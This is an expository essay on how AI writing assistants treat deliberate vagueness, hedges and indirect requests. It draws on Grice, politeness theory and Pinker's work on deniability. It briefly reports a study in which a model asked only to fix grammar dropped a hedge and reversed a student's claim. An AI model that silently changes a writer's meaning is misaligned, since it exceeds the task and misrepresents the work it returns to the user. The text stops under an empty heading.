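# How AI writing assistants should treat deliberate ambiguity and diplomatic indirectness

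## What deliberate vagueness is and where writing assistants meet it

Deliberate vagueness is the practice of wording a message less precisely than its sender could, because the imprecision does something useful. People do it when they turn down an invitation, hint at a price, or complain to a colleague they will have to sit next to on Monday. Many of them now pass such messages through a writing assistant, meaning an AI model that corrects, rewrites, drafts, translates or summarises a message for someone else to send or read. Take a supplier who writes to a client:

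> We may need to look again at the timing of phase two, and I'd welcome your thoughts.

The supplier is the sender, the person in whose name the message goes out, and expects to be late. The client is the recipient and will infer this if they have any experience of suppliers. Yet the sentence doesn't admit that anyone has broken the contract. It also lets the client propose a new date first, which is courteous and helps the supplier find out how much delay the client will accept. An assistant could undo all of this by changing a few words, and the result might well look like better writing.

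### How the message works

Several different things are going on in that one sentence, and linguists and philosophers have separate names for them.

Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings. The supplier's "we" could mean the supplier's own firm, which has a problem, or the supplier and the client together, who share a task. Vague wording has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Look again at" covers anything from a quick call to confirm the existing date to reopening the whole schedule, with no clear point where one becomes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as a term that is ambiguous but not obviously vague, and "is bald" as one that is vague but not ambiguous, since some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

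The same entry distinguishes both from leaving something out. A speaker with three sisters who announces a visit to "one of my sisters" has used words with a clear meaning and withheld a detail. The supplier likewise withholds the length of the delay. Everyday usage doesn't separate these cases. People describe American policy on Taiwan as "strategic ambiguity" although, as the encyclopedia points out, the policy works by being non-specific. In that looser sense, strategic ambiguity is any ambiguity or vagueness that a sender chooses for a purpose. Diplomats call it constructive ambiguity.

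"May" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim or request. *Intuition-Talk*, a paper on how philosophers qualify their claims, credits Lakoff with the term and divides hedges into shields, which weaken the writer's backing for a statement, and approximators, which blur its content. "May" is a shield. If the supplier had written of "a delay of three weeks or so", "or so" would be an approximator. An editor who deletes "or so" makes the delay more exact, but one who deletes "may" changes what the supplier has vouched for. "May" is also easy to find and delete. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, following the linguist Hyland, ranks "may" and "might" as the strongest indicators of hedging among the modal verbs used for it in scientific prose.

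The supplier never writes that phase two will be late. The delay is an implied meaning, which the sender intends the recipient to infer without stating it. Linguists call this an implicature, a term from the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained how such inferences work in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice observes that conversation is usually, to some degree, a joint effort. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under its more specific maxims, they should give enough information, avoid asserting what they believe false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. An implied meaning typically arises when a speaker openly falls short of a maxim and the hearer, still assuming cooperation, looks for a reason.

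Grice gives the example of a teacher writing a reference letter for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the candidate has excellent English and came regularly to tutorials. He could say more, because the candidate is his own pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more. If he were refusing to cooperate, he wouldn't have written at all. He must therefore want to convey something he is reluctant to put on paper, which is that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

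The client can reason about phase two in much the same way. The contract already gives a date. A supplier who expected to meet it would have no reason to bring up the timing, and this supplier is presumably not wasting the client's time. So the supplier must think the date is in doubt and expect the client to work that out.

The client cannot infer the length or cause of the delay from this reasoning. Grice held that when several explanations would each make sense of a remark, the implied meaning is the whole list of them joined by "or", and if the list is open, the meaning is indeterminate in the same way. The supplier's words would fit a late subcontractor, a staff shortage, or a mistake by the client that the supplier is too tactful to mention. Anyone who writes out the implied meaning in full has to rule out some of the possible explanations, and may rule out the correct one.

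The supplier also wants the client to accept a later date, but the sentence contains only an invitation to comment. This is indirectness, which means conveying a request, refusal or criticism through implied meaning instead of stating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* uses the everyday example "Could you close the door?" It has the form of a question, but hearers treat it as a request and get up.

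People are deliberately vague largely to protect face, a person's public self-image, which consists of the wish to be approved of and the wish not to be imposed on. Requests, refusals and criticisms are face-threatening acts because they put that image at risk. A plain announcement of delay would somewhat damage the supplier's reputation for reliability and would impose a new timetable on the client. Hedges, one of the many devices that politeness theory describes, soften such acts. *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy*, a study of Chinese scholars' spoken English, explains how they do this when academics contradict one another.

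### Five tasks and what each could do to it

Even when asked only to proofread, models sometimes change more than mistakes, so a message with nothing to correct, like the supplier's, can still lose its deliberate vagueness. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, together with a human expert's feedback on each. One instruction was to fix surface errors without changing the content. A student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", and the grammar edit by one model, Claude Haiku, dropped the "perhaps". It also reversed the comparison behind that conclusion, changing the student's claim that the perks did not outweigh the cons into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The expert's feedback may have prompted some of this, and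 a single example shows only that such changes happen. Removing the hedge from the supplier's message in the same way would give "We need to look again at the timing of phase two", which is grammatical but a firmer commitment than the supplier made.

Rewriting gives the assistant more freedom. Suppose the supplier asks for a clearer version and the assistant returns: "Phase two will be delayed. Please let us know which revised date would suit you." This is better business prose by most standards, but it also puts in writing, in the supplier's name, an admission the supplier had taken care to avoid. This happens partly because "clearer" can mean either easier to read or more explicit.

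A rewrite need not have this effect. On Grice's account, when an implied meaning depends on what a remark says and not on how it is phrased, a paraphrase with the same content will generally carry the implied meaning too. For example, "Could we talk about the phase-two schedule?" still hints at a delay. The hint would be lost if the rewrite mentioned the delay explicitly.

Drafting from a brief reverses the problem, because the vague sentence does not exist yet. The supplier might type: "phase 2 slipping about three weeks, subcontractor let us down, write to client, keep it friendly." The assistant now knows the cause and length of the delay, but not how much of that to tell the client. "Keep it friendly" sets the tone but leaves open whether to mention the subcontractor or the three weeks. An assistant that included everything could embarrass the supplier, and one that wrote only the original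 hint might withhold the figure the supplier meant to pass on.

Translation can require a choice that the supplier could avoid in English. Indonesian has two words for "we", *kami*, which excludes the person addressed, and *kita*, which includes them. A translator into Indonesian must therefore decide whether the supplier's firm or both parties have to look again at the timing, and either choice removes part of the ambiguity. Other losses are avoidable. A translator who renders "look again at the timing" with a verb meaning "postpone" makes the implied meaning explicit. If the translation is too literal, "I'd welcome your thoughts" may sound like idle curiosity, and the client may not realise that the supplier wants a reply about dates.

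Summarising is usually done for the recipient. Here, the client has sixty unread emails and asks for the gist of each. "Supplier says phase two is delayed" attributes to the supplier a statement it never made, and the client may forward it to a manager or a lawyer who never sees the original. "Supplier would like your thoughts on phase two" is faithful to the words but omits the warning. A longer summary could report the words and mark the delay as a likely inference. In this task the assistant works for the recipient, who has an interest in finding out what the supplier would rather not spell out, and it normally can't ask the supplier what the message meant.

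### How much chatbot use is writing

Writing is a large but shrinking share of what people do with chatbots. Luis Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reviews usage data that OpenAI released on October 26, 2026. Writing made up 21.4% of consumer ChatGPT requests in September 2026, down from 34.1% in July 2024. The category covers editing or critiquing text that the user supplies, personal writing and communication, translation, and generating summaries and arguments, so all five tasks fall within it. It also includes fiction. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT.

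Much of this is work on text that somebody has already written. According to a Harvard article on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of the writing messages asked the model to edit, critique or summarise existing text. That proportion cannot be carried over directly to the 2026 figures, because OpenAI has since enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months. The new series does not exactly match the old one, as Rijo notes in a second article, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026).

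A language model classified the million messages a month behind these numbers, and no human read them. None of its writing labels identifies messages with a delicate purpose, so the figures show only the size of the larger group that includes such messages. They probably also miss many relevant messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, excludes enterprise use, and reports that it likely underrepresents business use. For example, it would not include a supplier who writes to clients through an employer's enterprise account.

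### Deliberate or careless

Suppose three suppliers send the same sentence. The first knows that phase two will be three weeks late and has chosen each word carefully. The second has heard a rumour from the warehouse and does not know whether the date will hold. The third is in a hurry, writes "may need to look again at" out of habit, and would be dismayed to learn that the client read it as a pleasantry and booked a crew for the original date. An assistant that made the wording more definite would reveal what the first supplier chose not to say, make the second sound more certain than they are, and help the third be understood.

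The central difficulty for a writing assistant is that the same words may be deliberate or careless, and the text alone often does not show which. Grice's examples illustrate this. When someone asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France", the answer is vague because the speaker does not know the town, and the hearer should conclude this. The reference letter is also uninformative, but its reader knows that the teacher has more to tell. Grice also considers a speaker who gives far more assurance than anyone asked for. A hearer who thinks this "undesigned" may doubt that the speaker is really so certain, while one who thinks it "designed" takes it as an indirect way of conveying that the matter is controversial.

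Single words can be ambiguous in the same way. According to *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words*, a study of chat groups for university courses, someone who says "kind of" might be claiming not to know something or might be backing away from a commitment. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a case with higher stakes, in which doctors may tactfully tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally can misjudge their chances, however carefully the doctor chose the word.

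People who resolve these cases use information from outside the sentence. In Grice's account, a hearer works out an implied meaning from the context, background knowledge and the assumption that both sides share all the relevant information, as well as from the conventional meaning of the words and the cooperative principle. The client has the contract, a history with the supplier and perhaps a memory of how phase one went. An assistant given one pasted sentence and the instruction "improve this" has only the words and a general knowledge of how people talk.

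Sometimes the text helps show whether vagueness is deliberate. If an email gives clause numbers and exact delivery quantities but is vague about the date, the vagueness probably isn't careless. If the brief mentions three weeks, the supplier knows the number but may not want the client to have it. Earlier correspondence also helps by giving the assistant more of the context the client has, but many requests include none of this evidence.

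An assistant asked to improve the supplier's sentence can respond in four ways. It can keep the vagueness, leaving "may" and "look again at" in place and correcting any errors around them. It can make the meaning explicit by writing that phase two will probably be late and that the supplier would like to agree a new date. It can ask the supplier, before changing anything, whether to tell the client about the delay outright. Or it can offer both a guarded and a plain version, briefly explain how they differ, and let the supplier choose.

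## Politeness theory: how wording protects the people involved

The supplier's "may" and "I'd welcome your thoughts" are among many devices that soften a message. The standard account of why people use them comes from the linguistic anthropologists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In *Universals in language usage* (1978), they studied three unrelated languages in detail and noticed that their speakers construct polite sentences in remarkably similar ways. They proposed a single model to explain the similarity, and reissued it with a new introduction as *Politeness* (1987). Other linguists have objected to the model ever since, with good reason in places, but it remains useful for thinking about editing because it explains the purpose of words that look unnecessary.

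### From face to five strategies

Brown and Levinson took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In a 1955 essay, Goffman described face as the favourable image that a person claims during an encounter. This image lasts only while other people accept it, so everyone in the encounter has some interest in protecting everyone else's face as well as their own.

Brown and Levinson divide face into two wants, which they call negative and positive without implying that either is better. Negative face, in their definition as quoted in Chen's *Chinese Politeness*, is the want of every competent adult "that his actions be unimpeded by others". Positive face is the want that one's own wants "be desirable to at least some others".

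A request threatens the recipient's negative face, and criticism threatens their positive face. According to eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a teaching guide to the theory, speakers also threaten their own negative face when they thank someone or accept an offer, and their own positive face when they apologise. Brown and Levinson assume that a rational person who has to perform one of these face-threatening acts will look for wording that limits the damage.

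They sort the options into five strategies. Suppose an analyst at the supplier's firm wants somebody to check the new phase-two schedule before Friday.

1. The analyst can ask baldly: "Check the schedule before Friday."
2. Positive politeness appeals to the wish for approval: "You're the best person I know at spotting clashes. Shall we get this right before Friday?"
3. Negative politeness acknowledges that the recipient is free to refuse: "Sorry to ask, but could you possibly look at the schedule before Friday?"
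4. An off-record request is only a hint: "The schedule goes out on Friday and nobody but me has seen it." As the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) explains, nobody can hold the speaker to one particular intention.
5. The analyst can say nothing and check the schedule again alone.

Each step down the list lowers the risk to face but has its own drawback. A bald order is quick and hard to misread, which is why people use one in an emergency. A recipient may miss a hint, and a person who says nothing gets no help. Heavy softening may also lead the recipient to conclude that the favour must be a large one.

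### Working out the weight

How far down the list a speaker should go depends on the weight of the act, W:

> W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

S is the speaker and H the hearer. D is the social distance between them, which is the same in both directions. P is the hearer's power over the speaker, so it changes when the two swap roles. R is how much the act counts as an imposition in their culture.

Brown and Levinson put no numbers on any of this. Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, supplied some in order to test the formula. She let D and P run from 0 to 3, and R from 1 to 3 on the ground that every utterance imposes a little. She then placed the strategies on the same range as W, with bald speech at 1, positive politeness at 4, negative politeness at 6 and hints at 9. Here is the analyst's request on her scale, with invented values:

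| Who asks whom | D | P | R | W | Nearest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst asks a colleague at the next desk | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Positive politeness |
| Analyst asks a director | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Negative politeness |
| Director asks the analyst | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Positive politeness |

Because the formula is a sum, very different situations can have the same weight. Asking a stranger for a trivial favour (3 + 0 + 1) comes to 4, and so does asking a colleague for a huge one (1 + 0 + 3), so nobody can tell from a softened sentence why it was softened.

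Hoebe tried the formula on three radio plays by Tom Stoppard. For each character in each scene, she compared the predicted weight with the average politeness of the character's lines, and the two correlated at 0.85. That correlation is inflated because she had first multiplied both sets of values by the character's number of utterances, so talkative characters would have scored high on both anyway. When she compared the values directly, predicted and observed politeness differed significantly overall and in scenes of fewer than ten utterances. The formula fitted longer scenes better, partly because blunt lines and hints average out over a long conversation, which they have less room to do in an email.

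The characters who broke the pattern resemble people in real life. A taxi driver is blunt with many people. A former servant girl who has married the son of the household still speaks to others as carefully as she did in service. A boss who has run out of patience fires his employee without softening the news. The theory's three variables, social distance (D), power (P) and the size of the imposition (R), don't account for habit or temper.

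Song (2017), in *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, found that the size of the imposition (R) had no statistically significant effect on speakers' judgements of politeness among American, East Asian and Latin American subjects. R may therefore matter less than the theory requires. Grainger points out that the theory treats power and distance as background variables that speakers assess when choosing a strategy. These variables may change during a long email thread, since two people can become friendlier or fall out as they write.

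### Words that look like clutter

This is the analyst's request to the director, with the sort of softening that a weight of 7 calls for:

> I'm sorry to bother you, but I was wondering whether you might possibly have time for a quick look at the schedule before Friday. I'd be really grateful.

An editor could cut these 28 words to seven: "Please look at the schedule before Friday." The shorter version keeps the task and the date but loses most of what Brown and Levinson would call negative politeness.

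| Words cut | What they did |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to bother you" | Admitted that the request is an interruption |
| "I was wondering whether" | Presented the request as a passing thought, which is easier to turn down than an instruction |
| "might possibly" | Showed that the analyst half expects a no, so a refusal would embarrass nobody |
| "quick" | Made the favour smaller |
| "I'd be really grateful" | Accepted a debt in return |

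Style guides also discourage several constructions that Brown and Levinson list as polite. One is the passive, as in "the deadline was missed", which avoids saying who missed it. Another is stating a general rule instead of giving an order, as in "visitors sign in at the desk". Positive politeness also uses wording that can look like padding, such as first names, small talk about the weekend, and "as you know", which credits the recipient with knowing.

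Some of this really is clutter, depending on who reads it. The colleague at the next desk would find the 28-word version odd.

### Indirect and polite are different things

In Blum-Kulka's *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), speakers of Hebrew and English rated requests for directness and politeness. Both groups rated conventionally indirect requests, such as "Can you open the window?", as the most polite, ahead of hints, even though a hint carries less risk to face than a question. They hardly regarded the conventional requests as indirect. On a scale where higher numbers meant less direct, these requests averaged 3.0 in Hebrew and 2.7 in English, while hints averaged 7.1 and 6.4.

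Blum-Kulka's explanation is that a hint imposes on the hearer, who has to work out what the speaker wants. A conventional question looks indirect but doesn't require that work. She left open whether the same holds everywhere. Israelis rated hints as less polite than Americans did, which Blum-Kulka links to the Israeli respect for *dugri*, or straight talk. The theory can account for that difference, because Brown and Levinson allow that a culture may value sincerity or efficiency above face. The theory less easily explains why hints were rated less polite than questions in both languages. A defender could reply that the five strategies are ordered by risk, and that people rating politeness are also judging something else.

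Making a message more explicit can therefore make it more polite. An assistant that changed "The schedule goes out on Friday and nobody but me has seen it" to "Could you check the schedule?" would probably make the request both clearer and more polite, but the analyst could no longer deny having made it.

*Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation* (Pinker, 2011) reports experiments in which speakers with a needy request preferred to be polite but direct. Bribes, threats and sexual advances called for indirectness instead, and elaborate courtesy would make a sexual advance ridiculous.

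### Politeness by habit

Conventional requests also depend on their exact wording. In an experiment by the psychologist Herbert Clark, cited by Blum-Kulka, people were more likely to supply the information and ignore the literal question when it began "Can you tell me" than when it began "Are you able to tell me". The two phrases mean much the same, but only the first is a stock way of asking. In Blum-Kulka's own test, half the informants thought that "Can you open the window?", seen out of context, could be either a question or a request. When "please" was added, all of them took it as a request. An editor who deletes that "please" as filler may therefore make a clear request ambiguous.

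The linguist Marina Terkourafi argues that speakers mostly learn which expression goes with which kind of situation, rather than working out how to be polite each time. In her account, hearers find an expression polite because it is the usual one in that situation. On this view, an elaborately courteous rewrite could still fail to come across as polite because nobody talks that way.

Habit doesn't seem to replace calculation altogether. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes an experiment with an artificial language, designed so that the most effective form could differ from the most common one. Speakers in the baseline condition favoured the more effective form. That supports the strategic side of Brown and Levinson's account, though people have no time to grow attached to the conventions of an invented language.

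Terkourafi and Pinker also disagree about why people hint to those they are close to. In one of Terkourafi's examples, a mother tells her grown daughter, "The baby is going to the other room." Terkourafi thinks the hint emphasizes what the two have in common. Pinker suspects that the mother, if she is hinting at all, wants to avoid ordering an adult about. Under either explanation, the hint doesn't indicate distance between them.

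### The Japanese objection

Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, disputed the theory's claim to be universal. Pizziconi sets out their case in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* before answering it. Matsumoto starts with "Today is Saturday", a sentence that threatens nobody and needs no softening. It has at least three versions in Japanese, ending in *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, and the speaker has to choose one according to their relationship with the hearer, so they can't avoid marking politeness.

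Her second example is the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, literally "please treat me favourably". It is polite even though it asks a favour of someone the speaker has just met. Matsumoto concludes that Japanese speakers care more about acknowledging their position among others than about being left alone. Ide similarly distinguishes volition, the strategic politeness that Brown and Levinson describe, from discernment, the use of forms that social norms require. She considers discernment more prominent in Japanese.

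Pizziconi grants that the theory neglects obligatory honorifics, but thinks critics overstate the implications. Japanese speakers do guard personal territory. They may soften "You are too overjoyed" into a negative question, much as an English speaker says "I don't think John's plan is good" instead of "John's plan is not good". Pizziconi also argues that Japanese speakers use honorifics as strategically as English speakers use their own polite forms. In her view, cultures differ in what counts as losing face and how openly people must attend to face. *A study of linguistic politeness in Japanese*, which draws on television dramas, similarly concludes that face applies to Japanese, though social norms and the immediate context shape how it applies.

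Whoever is right, translators into Japanese must choose a level of formality, much as translators into Indonesian must choose between two words for "we". An assistant that translates "The schedule is ready" into Japanese therefore adds a judgement about the writer and reader that the English doesn't contain.

### A speaker who wants to seem honest and kind

Brown and Levinson's formula estimates how much softening to expect but doesn't predict the words. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicts them for a very small vocabulary. In their example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Her opinion is a rating from zero to three hearts, and she can tell him that the poem was or wasn't terrible, bad, good or amazing.

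Ann may want to inform Bob and to make him feel good. She may also want him to see that she cares about both. The model gives each phrase w a score, or utility:

> U(w) = ω₁ ln P(s | w) + ω₂ E[V(s) | w] + ω₃ ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

The first term measures information. P(s | w) is the probability that Bob assigns to the true rating s after hearing the phrase, and its logarithm is zero if he is certain of the truth and falls as he considers it less likely. The second term measures kindness by the number of hearts Bob will expect to have earned. In the third, φ is the mix of honesty and kindness that Ann would like Bob to see in her, and P(φ | w) is how strongly the phrase leads him to see it. C is the penalty for extra words, and the three ω's are the weights Ann gives to her goals. The higher a phrase scores, the more likely she is to choose it.

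The third term requires Bob to reason about Ann. He imagines her as a simpler speaker who only balances honesty and kindness, and works out what rating and what motives would have led her to say what she did. If she says "amazing", he remains unsure about the poem, because a kind person might say that about any poem. If she says "terrible", he can be fairly sure that the poem was bad and that she wasn't trying to be nice.

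Invented numbers can illustrate what the third term adds. Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts and the first two weights are both 1. If Ann says "terrible", Bob is 90% sure of the truth and expects 0.1 hearts, so the score is −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. If she says "amazing", he gives the truth a 5% chance and expects 2.6 hearts, so the score is −3.0 + 2.6 = −0.4. For "not terrible", the figures might be 25% and 1.2 hearts, which gives −1.4 + 1.2 = −0.2, minus a penalty for the extra word. If only information and kindness counted, Ann should say "terrible". "Not terrible" scores highest only if she also gets enough credit for trying to be both honest and kind.

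To test the model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people in the United States twelve scenarios each. These covered all four ratings and three goals for Ann: to inform, to be kind, or to do both. Participants chose what she would say. When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, they chose phrases like "It wasn't terrible" more often than when she had only one of those goals.

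The full model explained 97% of the variance in these choices, and a version without the kindness term explained 96%. But a comparison that penalises models for unnecessary flexibility favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work deserved zero hearts.

When Ann's goal was to be both informative and kind, the fitted weights were 0.54 for how she came across, 0.36 for informing Bob and only 0.11 for making him feel good. On these figures, tact has a lot to do with the speaker's own reputation. But the participants were choosing from eight phrases to guess what a fictional woman would say, and nobody's feelings were at stake. Yoon and colleagues add that their account doesn't require a conflict between speaker and listener, and they expect plausible deniability to matter more when there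 is one.

### What happens when an editor changes the softening

If an assistant sends the director the seven-word version, the theory predicts that the director will look for a relationship that fits the wording. The director may conclude that the analyst thinks they are close friends, that the director has no authority, or that the job is trivial, though the analyst meant none of these. The colleague who receives the softened 28-word version may instead wonder whether the favour is bigger than it looks, or whether the two of them have fallen out.

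The model of Yoon and colleagues also applies to smaller edits. Plain-language advice often favours positive wording, so an assistant might change "not terrible" to "good". In the model's word meanings, "good" fits work worth two or three hearts, while "not terrible" can also fit work worth one, so the edit would make the writer's verdict more favourable. Changing the phrase to "bad" would make the verdict plainer but remove the evidence that the writer was trying to be kind.

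Both accounts mainly explain how speakers choose their words. Neither predicts how much a particular recipient will mind, and a busy director may even prefer the short version. The formula also depends on values that may not be in the message. If the analyst and the director have been friends since university, D falls to 0 and the weight drops from 7 to 5, which on Hoebe's scale calls for a mix of positive and negative politeness. The analyst could keep the apology and add a joke.

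## Deniability and agreement: what vagueness does for the sender

Politeness theory assumes that sender and recipient help each other save face. But many vague messages go to people who might use a plain message against the sender. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) offer a theory for those cases. They observe that most relationships mix cooperation with conflict, so a speaker often can't tell which a proposal will meet. A hint, they argue, gives the speaker deniability, avoids a clash over what sort of relationship the two people have, and keeps an awkward fact from becoming common knowledge.

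### The driver and the officer

An officer has stopped a driver for running a red light. The driver would rather pay a bribe than a fine, but some officers are corrupt and others will arrest him for offering one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine is 100, a bribe costs 50, an arrest costs 1,000, and 60% of officers are corrupt.

| What the driver says | Cost with a corrupt officer (60%) | Cost with an honest officer (40%) | Expected cost |
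|---|---|---|---|
| "If you let me go, I'll pay you 50" | 50 | 1,000 | 430 |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Maybe we could take care of it here" | 50 | 100 | 70 |

The open offer costs 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 430 on average. The hint costs 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70, because a corrupt officer takes the bribe and an honest one just writes the ticket.

That holds only while honest officers let the hint pass. If an honest officer arrests the driver with probability h, the expected cost rises to 70 + 360h, which exceeds the cost of silence once h is above about 8%. Corrupt officers may also miss the hint. If they take it up with probability a, the expected cost is 100 − 30a + 360h, so hinting beats silence only when a is more than twelve times h. The driver therefore needs a hint that a corrupt officer is much more likely to take up than an honest officer is to make an arrest over.

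Pinker and colleagues show that without such a difference, hinting is never the best choice. If both kinds of officer are equally ready to act on any given wording, a hint's expected cost lies between that of silence and that of an open offer, in proportion to how often officers act on it. A phrase that every officer acts on half the time would cost 265, halfway between 100 for silence and 430 for an open offer. The driver should then say nothing, or offer the money openly if honest officers are rare enough (here, about 5% or fewer).

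Pinker (2007), in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, argues that an honest officer may ignore a driver's hint at a bribe, even when he understands it, because some innocent drivers say the same thing and a false arrest can have serious consequences. The guilty driver's deniability therefore depends on other people using the same words innocently. A phrase that only bribers use would give him very little.

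### The rival job offer

Most people who hint at work have nothing criminal in mind, but their choices can have the same structure. Suppose an employee has an offer from a competitor, would rather stay, and writes to her manager:

> I've been thinking about the next few years here, and I'd like to find a time to talk about my role and pay.

A manager who wants to keep the sender may guess that another employer has approached her, and offer her more money. A manager who regards rival offers as disloyal can treat the email as a routine request for a career chat, which leaves her roughly where she was. Contented colleagues send similar emails every spring, so a manager who punished everyone who sent one would upset many loyal staff.

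Now suppose she has told a writing assistant about the offer and asks it to make the email clearer. It might write, "I have an offer from a competitor and would like you to match it." This is like replacing the driver's hint with the open offer, which raised the expected cost from 70 to 430. The new sentence is shorter and easier to understand, and she may well send it without noticing the difference.

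The comparison with the driver is imperfect because an officer needs evidence that will stand up in court, while a manager can deny someone a promotion without any. If managers often punish people on suspicion, hinting loses its advantage over staying silent.

Plain speech can also be the better choice. If 90% of managers would respond well, three in ten of those managers miss the hint, and a bad reaction costs 200 instead of 1,000, the open request has an expected cost of 65, compared with 68.5 for the hint. The employee may have some idea which of these situations she is in, but an assistant that has seen only her draft has almost none.

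### Relationships and common knowledge

Nobody goes to prison for trying to bribe a head waiter, yet a journalist whom *Gourmet* magazine sent to do it dreaded the task and fell back on lines such as "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation". Pinker and colleagues explain this with the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that relationships fall into a few types, each with its own rules about who may take or ask for what. They use three: dominance, communal sharing between family or close friends, and the trading of favours. A head waiter has a form of dominance because he allots tables as he pleases. A bribe treats him as a trading partner, and if he doesn't accept that, both people feel awkward. He can ignore a hint without that awkwardness. Likewise, a manager who thinks of pay as hers to award may dislike a demand to match an outside offer, even if she would have paid the same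 sum unprompted.

Pinker and colleagues use the idea of common knowledge to explain why deniability can matter even when a hint fools nobody, as when the manager knows what the email means and the employee knows that she knows. A fact is common knowledge when each person knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone in the crowd could already see that the emperor was naked, but once the boy said so aloud, they could no longer pretend that the others hadn't noticed.

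Suppose the manager responds to the hint by saying that budgets are tight this year. The employee has her answer, but she can tell herself that the manager may not have caught on, and the manager can suppose that she thinks so. Both can carry on as before. If she had made an explicit demand and the manager had explicitly refused, she would have to leave or show that she was bluffing. Pinker and colleagues conclude that a hint's deniability needs only to be possible, not plausible. If they are right, "the recipient will have guessed anyway" is a poor reason for an assistant to spell something out.

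### Testing the theory

In the first of three experiments in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010), 114 people answered an online questionnaire about a sexual advance after dinner, a bribe to a police officer, a professor's threat to a student's fellowship, and a new financial analyst's request for help. They rated five wordings, from blunt to very indirect, and picked the one closest to what the character would say. Most picked a hint for the advance (91%), the threat (86%) and the bribe (58%). Between 21% and 34% did so for the analyst's request, which had eight versions that varied the helper's seniority, how well the two knew each other, and how long the job would take.

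Participants preferred a deferential but direct request in all eight. They became more deferential as the favour became more delicate, but they did not turn to hints, although Brown and Levinson's ordering of strategies predicts that they would. The size of the threat to face can't explain the difference either, since participants rated the most delicate favour about as high as the bribe on power, distance and imposition, and higher than the professor's threat.

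The second experiment gave the driver's problem to Harvard undergraduates, 23 of whom gave usable answers. They imagined a road trip through a fictitious former Soviet republic and divided 100 points among four things they could say to the police, ranging from "I've really learned my lesson" to an open offer of fifty dollars. Their choices became vaguer as the share of honest officers rose and more direct when the ticket cost more. They also expected honest officers to be less likely to arrest a driver for a hint than corrupt officers were to accept one. The model depends on this assumption. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with 83 people about the sexual advance, where no court is involved.

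These results support the theory, but the second experiment was small, and its participants had practised on four encounters with feedback calculated from the payoffs. They may have learned part of the strategy from that practice, even though the test used new wordings. Participants also stayed fairly vague when every officer was corrupt and hinting had no financial benefit. Lee and Pinker attribute this to the emotional difficulty of challenging an officer's authority.

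In the third experiment, 31 Harvard undergraduates judged how sure the listener would be of what the speaker meant. All but one said an officer would be 100% certain about the open bribe. For a thinly veiled one, the median answer was 99%. Lee and Pinker take this one-point difference as evidence that people regard explicit words as different in kind from veiled ones. The answer sheet may have contributed to this result, because it listed 99% ("virtually certain") and 100% ("absolutely certain") as choices, while anyone who wanted to say 95% had to write the number in.

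The same students judged how sure the driver would be that the officer had understood, how sure the officer would be that the driver realised this, and so on. Certainty about the open bribe stayed close to 100% at every step, while certainty about the hints fell. Some of that fall is arithmetic, because Lee and Pinker multiplied the judgements together, and three steps at 90% give 73%. The steady certainty about the open bribe is better evidence for their account of common knowledge, because participants had to answer the same convoluted questions about it.

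One of the theory's predictions failed. A hint should lose force as people repeat it, since outsiders lack the context, but participants thought that a friend who heard about the advance afterwards would be *more* certain of what the man meant than the woman he said it to. Lee and Pinker reply that the open version still left no one in doubt, so the hint kept some advantage. The result is less comforting for someone who hints by email, because people forward emails, and a colleague who reads one without the context may be less willing than the recipient to give the sender the benefit of the doubt.

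### Doubts about deniability

All these participants were imagining what fictional characters would say and think, so the experiments show what people expect of hints, not how often hints protect anyone. *Communication and deniability* argues that a speaker can in theory always deny an implied meaning, but that some denials are far more credible than others. The employee could credibly say that she only wanted a career chat, but she would struggle to do so if she had written "before I make any decisions about my future".

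*Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* reviews experiments on negated adjectives, such as "not good", and finds that deniability could explain the results, but so could politeness or a preference for sounding positive.

The model is also hard to test once awkwardness counts as a loss to the speaker. Almost any hint then fits, because an observer can always suppose that plain words would have been awkward. The theory is easiest to test where someone can state the possible losses in advance, as in the bribery trials, but those cases are also the least like ordinary correspondence.

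Deniability protects people with bad intentions as readily as it protects the employee, so developers have a reason to limit it.

### A rough answer that the client can believe

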